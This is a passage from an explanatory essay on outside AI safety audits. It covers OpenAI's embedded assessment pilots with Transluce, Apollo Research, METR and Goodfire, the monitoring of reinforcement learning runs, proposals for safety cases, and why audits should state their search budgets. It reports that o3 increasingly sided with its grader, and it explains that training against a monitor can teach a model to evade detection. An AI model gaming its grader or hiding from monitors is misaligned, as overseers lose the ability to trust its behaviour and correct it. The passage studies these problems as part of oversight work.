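OpenAI announced a similar programme on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published their terms in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices, starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will audit evaluators directly by examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward). Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce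 accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team that will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned in talks with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

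| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas | Selected models and tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them | OpenAI can request them |
| May say how redactions affected the conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

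Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee also hears disputes over access and redactions. The terms Transluce lists give it no authority over training or release, so its influence depends on the committee and on public opinion.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers employee-level access, but these arrangements fall short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the programme as a whole but agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract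 work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may improve the models without giving outsiders much assurance.

### Auditing a training run

METR's planned work at OpenAI concerns search effort most directly. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using models saved at several points during training. METR can compare these models to see how behaviour changes as search effort grows, which it could not do by testing only the finished model. Højmark and colleagues needed such a series to detect that o3 increasingly sided with its grader.

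Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Outsiders can't learn about these procedures just by testing the model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and so before they increase search effort. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind common in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. If someone outside the training team had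 to approve the documentation, the decision to search harder would be separate from the judgement that the evaluator is good enough.

In October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This coverage was new, since METR had reported a week earlier, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing the monitoring system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, again lists monitoring during training, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

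A monitor remains an independent check only while nobody trains the model to satisfy it. If the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, training can exploit it like any other evaluator, and a fall in reported problems may mean only that the model has learned to avoid detection. The people who design the reward therefore have to leave the monitor out of it, even when its warnings would make a convenient training signal.

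### Why audits must state the search budget

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Others can repeat a test only if they know how many attempts the system had, how long each could run, what each cost, and which safeguards were active.

A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute illustrates what to record. The institute gave OpenAI models a simulated company network to break into. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states at the outset that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

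GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its success rate is 100 percent without the interrupted run and 92 percent if that run counts as a failure. The difference is small here, but an auditor who may drop interrupted runs without saying so could make a bad result look considerably better. Reporting both rates avoids this problem.

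Cost figures need similar care. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), while the institute put the model's median cost at $168. The quickest of 12 runs was selected, like the winning score in best-of-N, so its figures would tend to fall with more runs. The median doesn't have this bias, so it is a better basis for comparing tests with different numbers of runs.

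The number of attempts matters even more when a model fails. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts. In an audit with 12 attempts, it would have a 54 percent chance of failing every time, and the auditor might report that it can't do the task. A user who makes 100 attempts would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 each, those attempts would cost $16,800. With 95 percent confidence, 12 failures in 12 attempts rule out only success rates above 22 percent.

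If an audit states its budget, the developer can also see when to repeat the audit, such as when users get higher effort settings or attempts become cheaper. But companies have a reason to withhold this information. Anthropic lists details of computing and training, the usual measures of search effort, among its examples of commercially sensitive information that it can't share publicly. An auditor could instead publish a range, or state that the tested budget was at least as large as any that users can buy.
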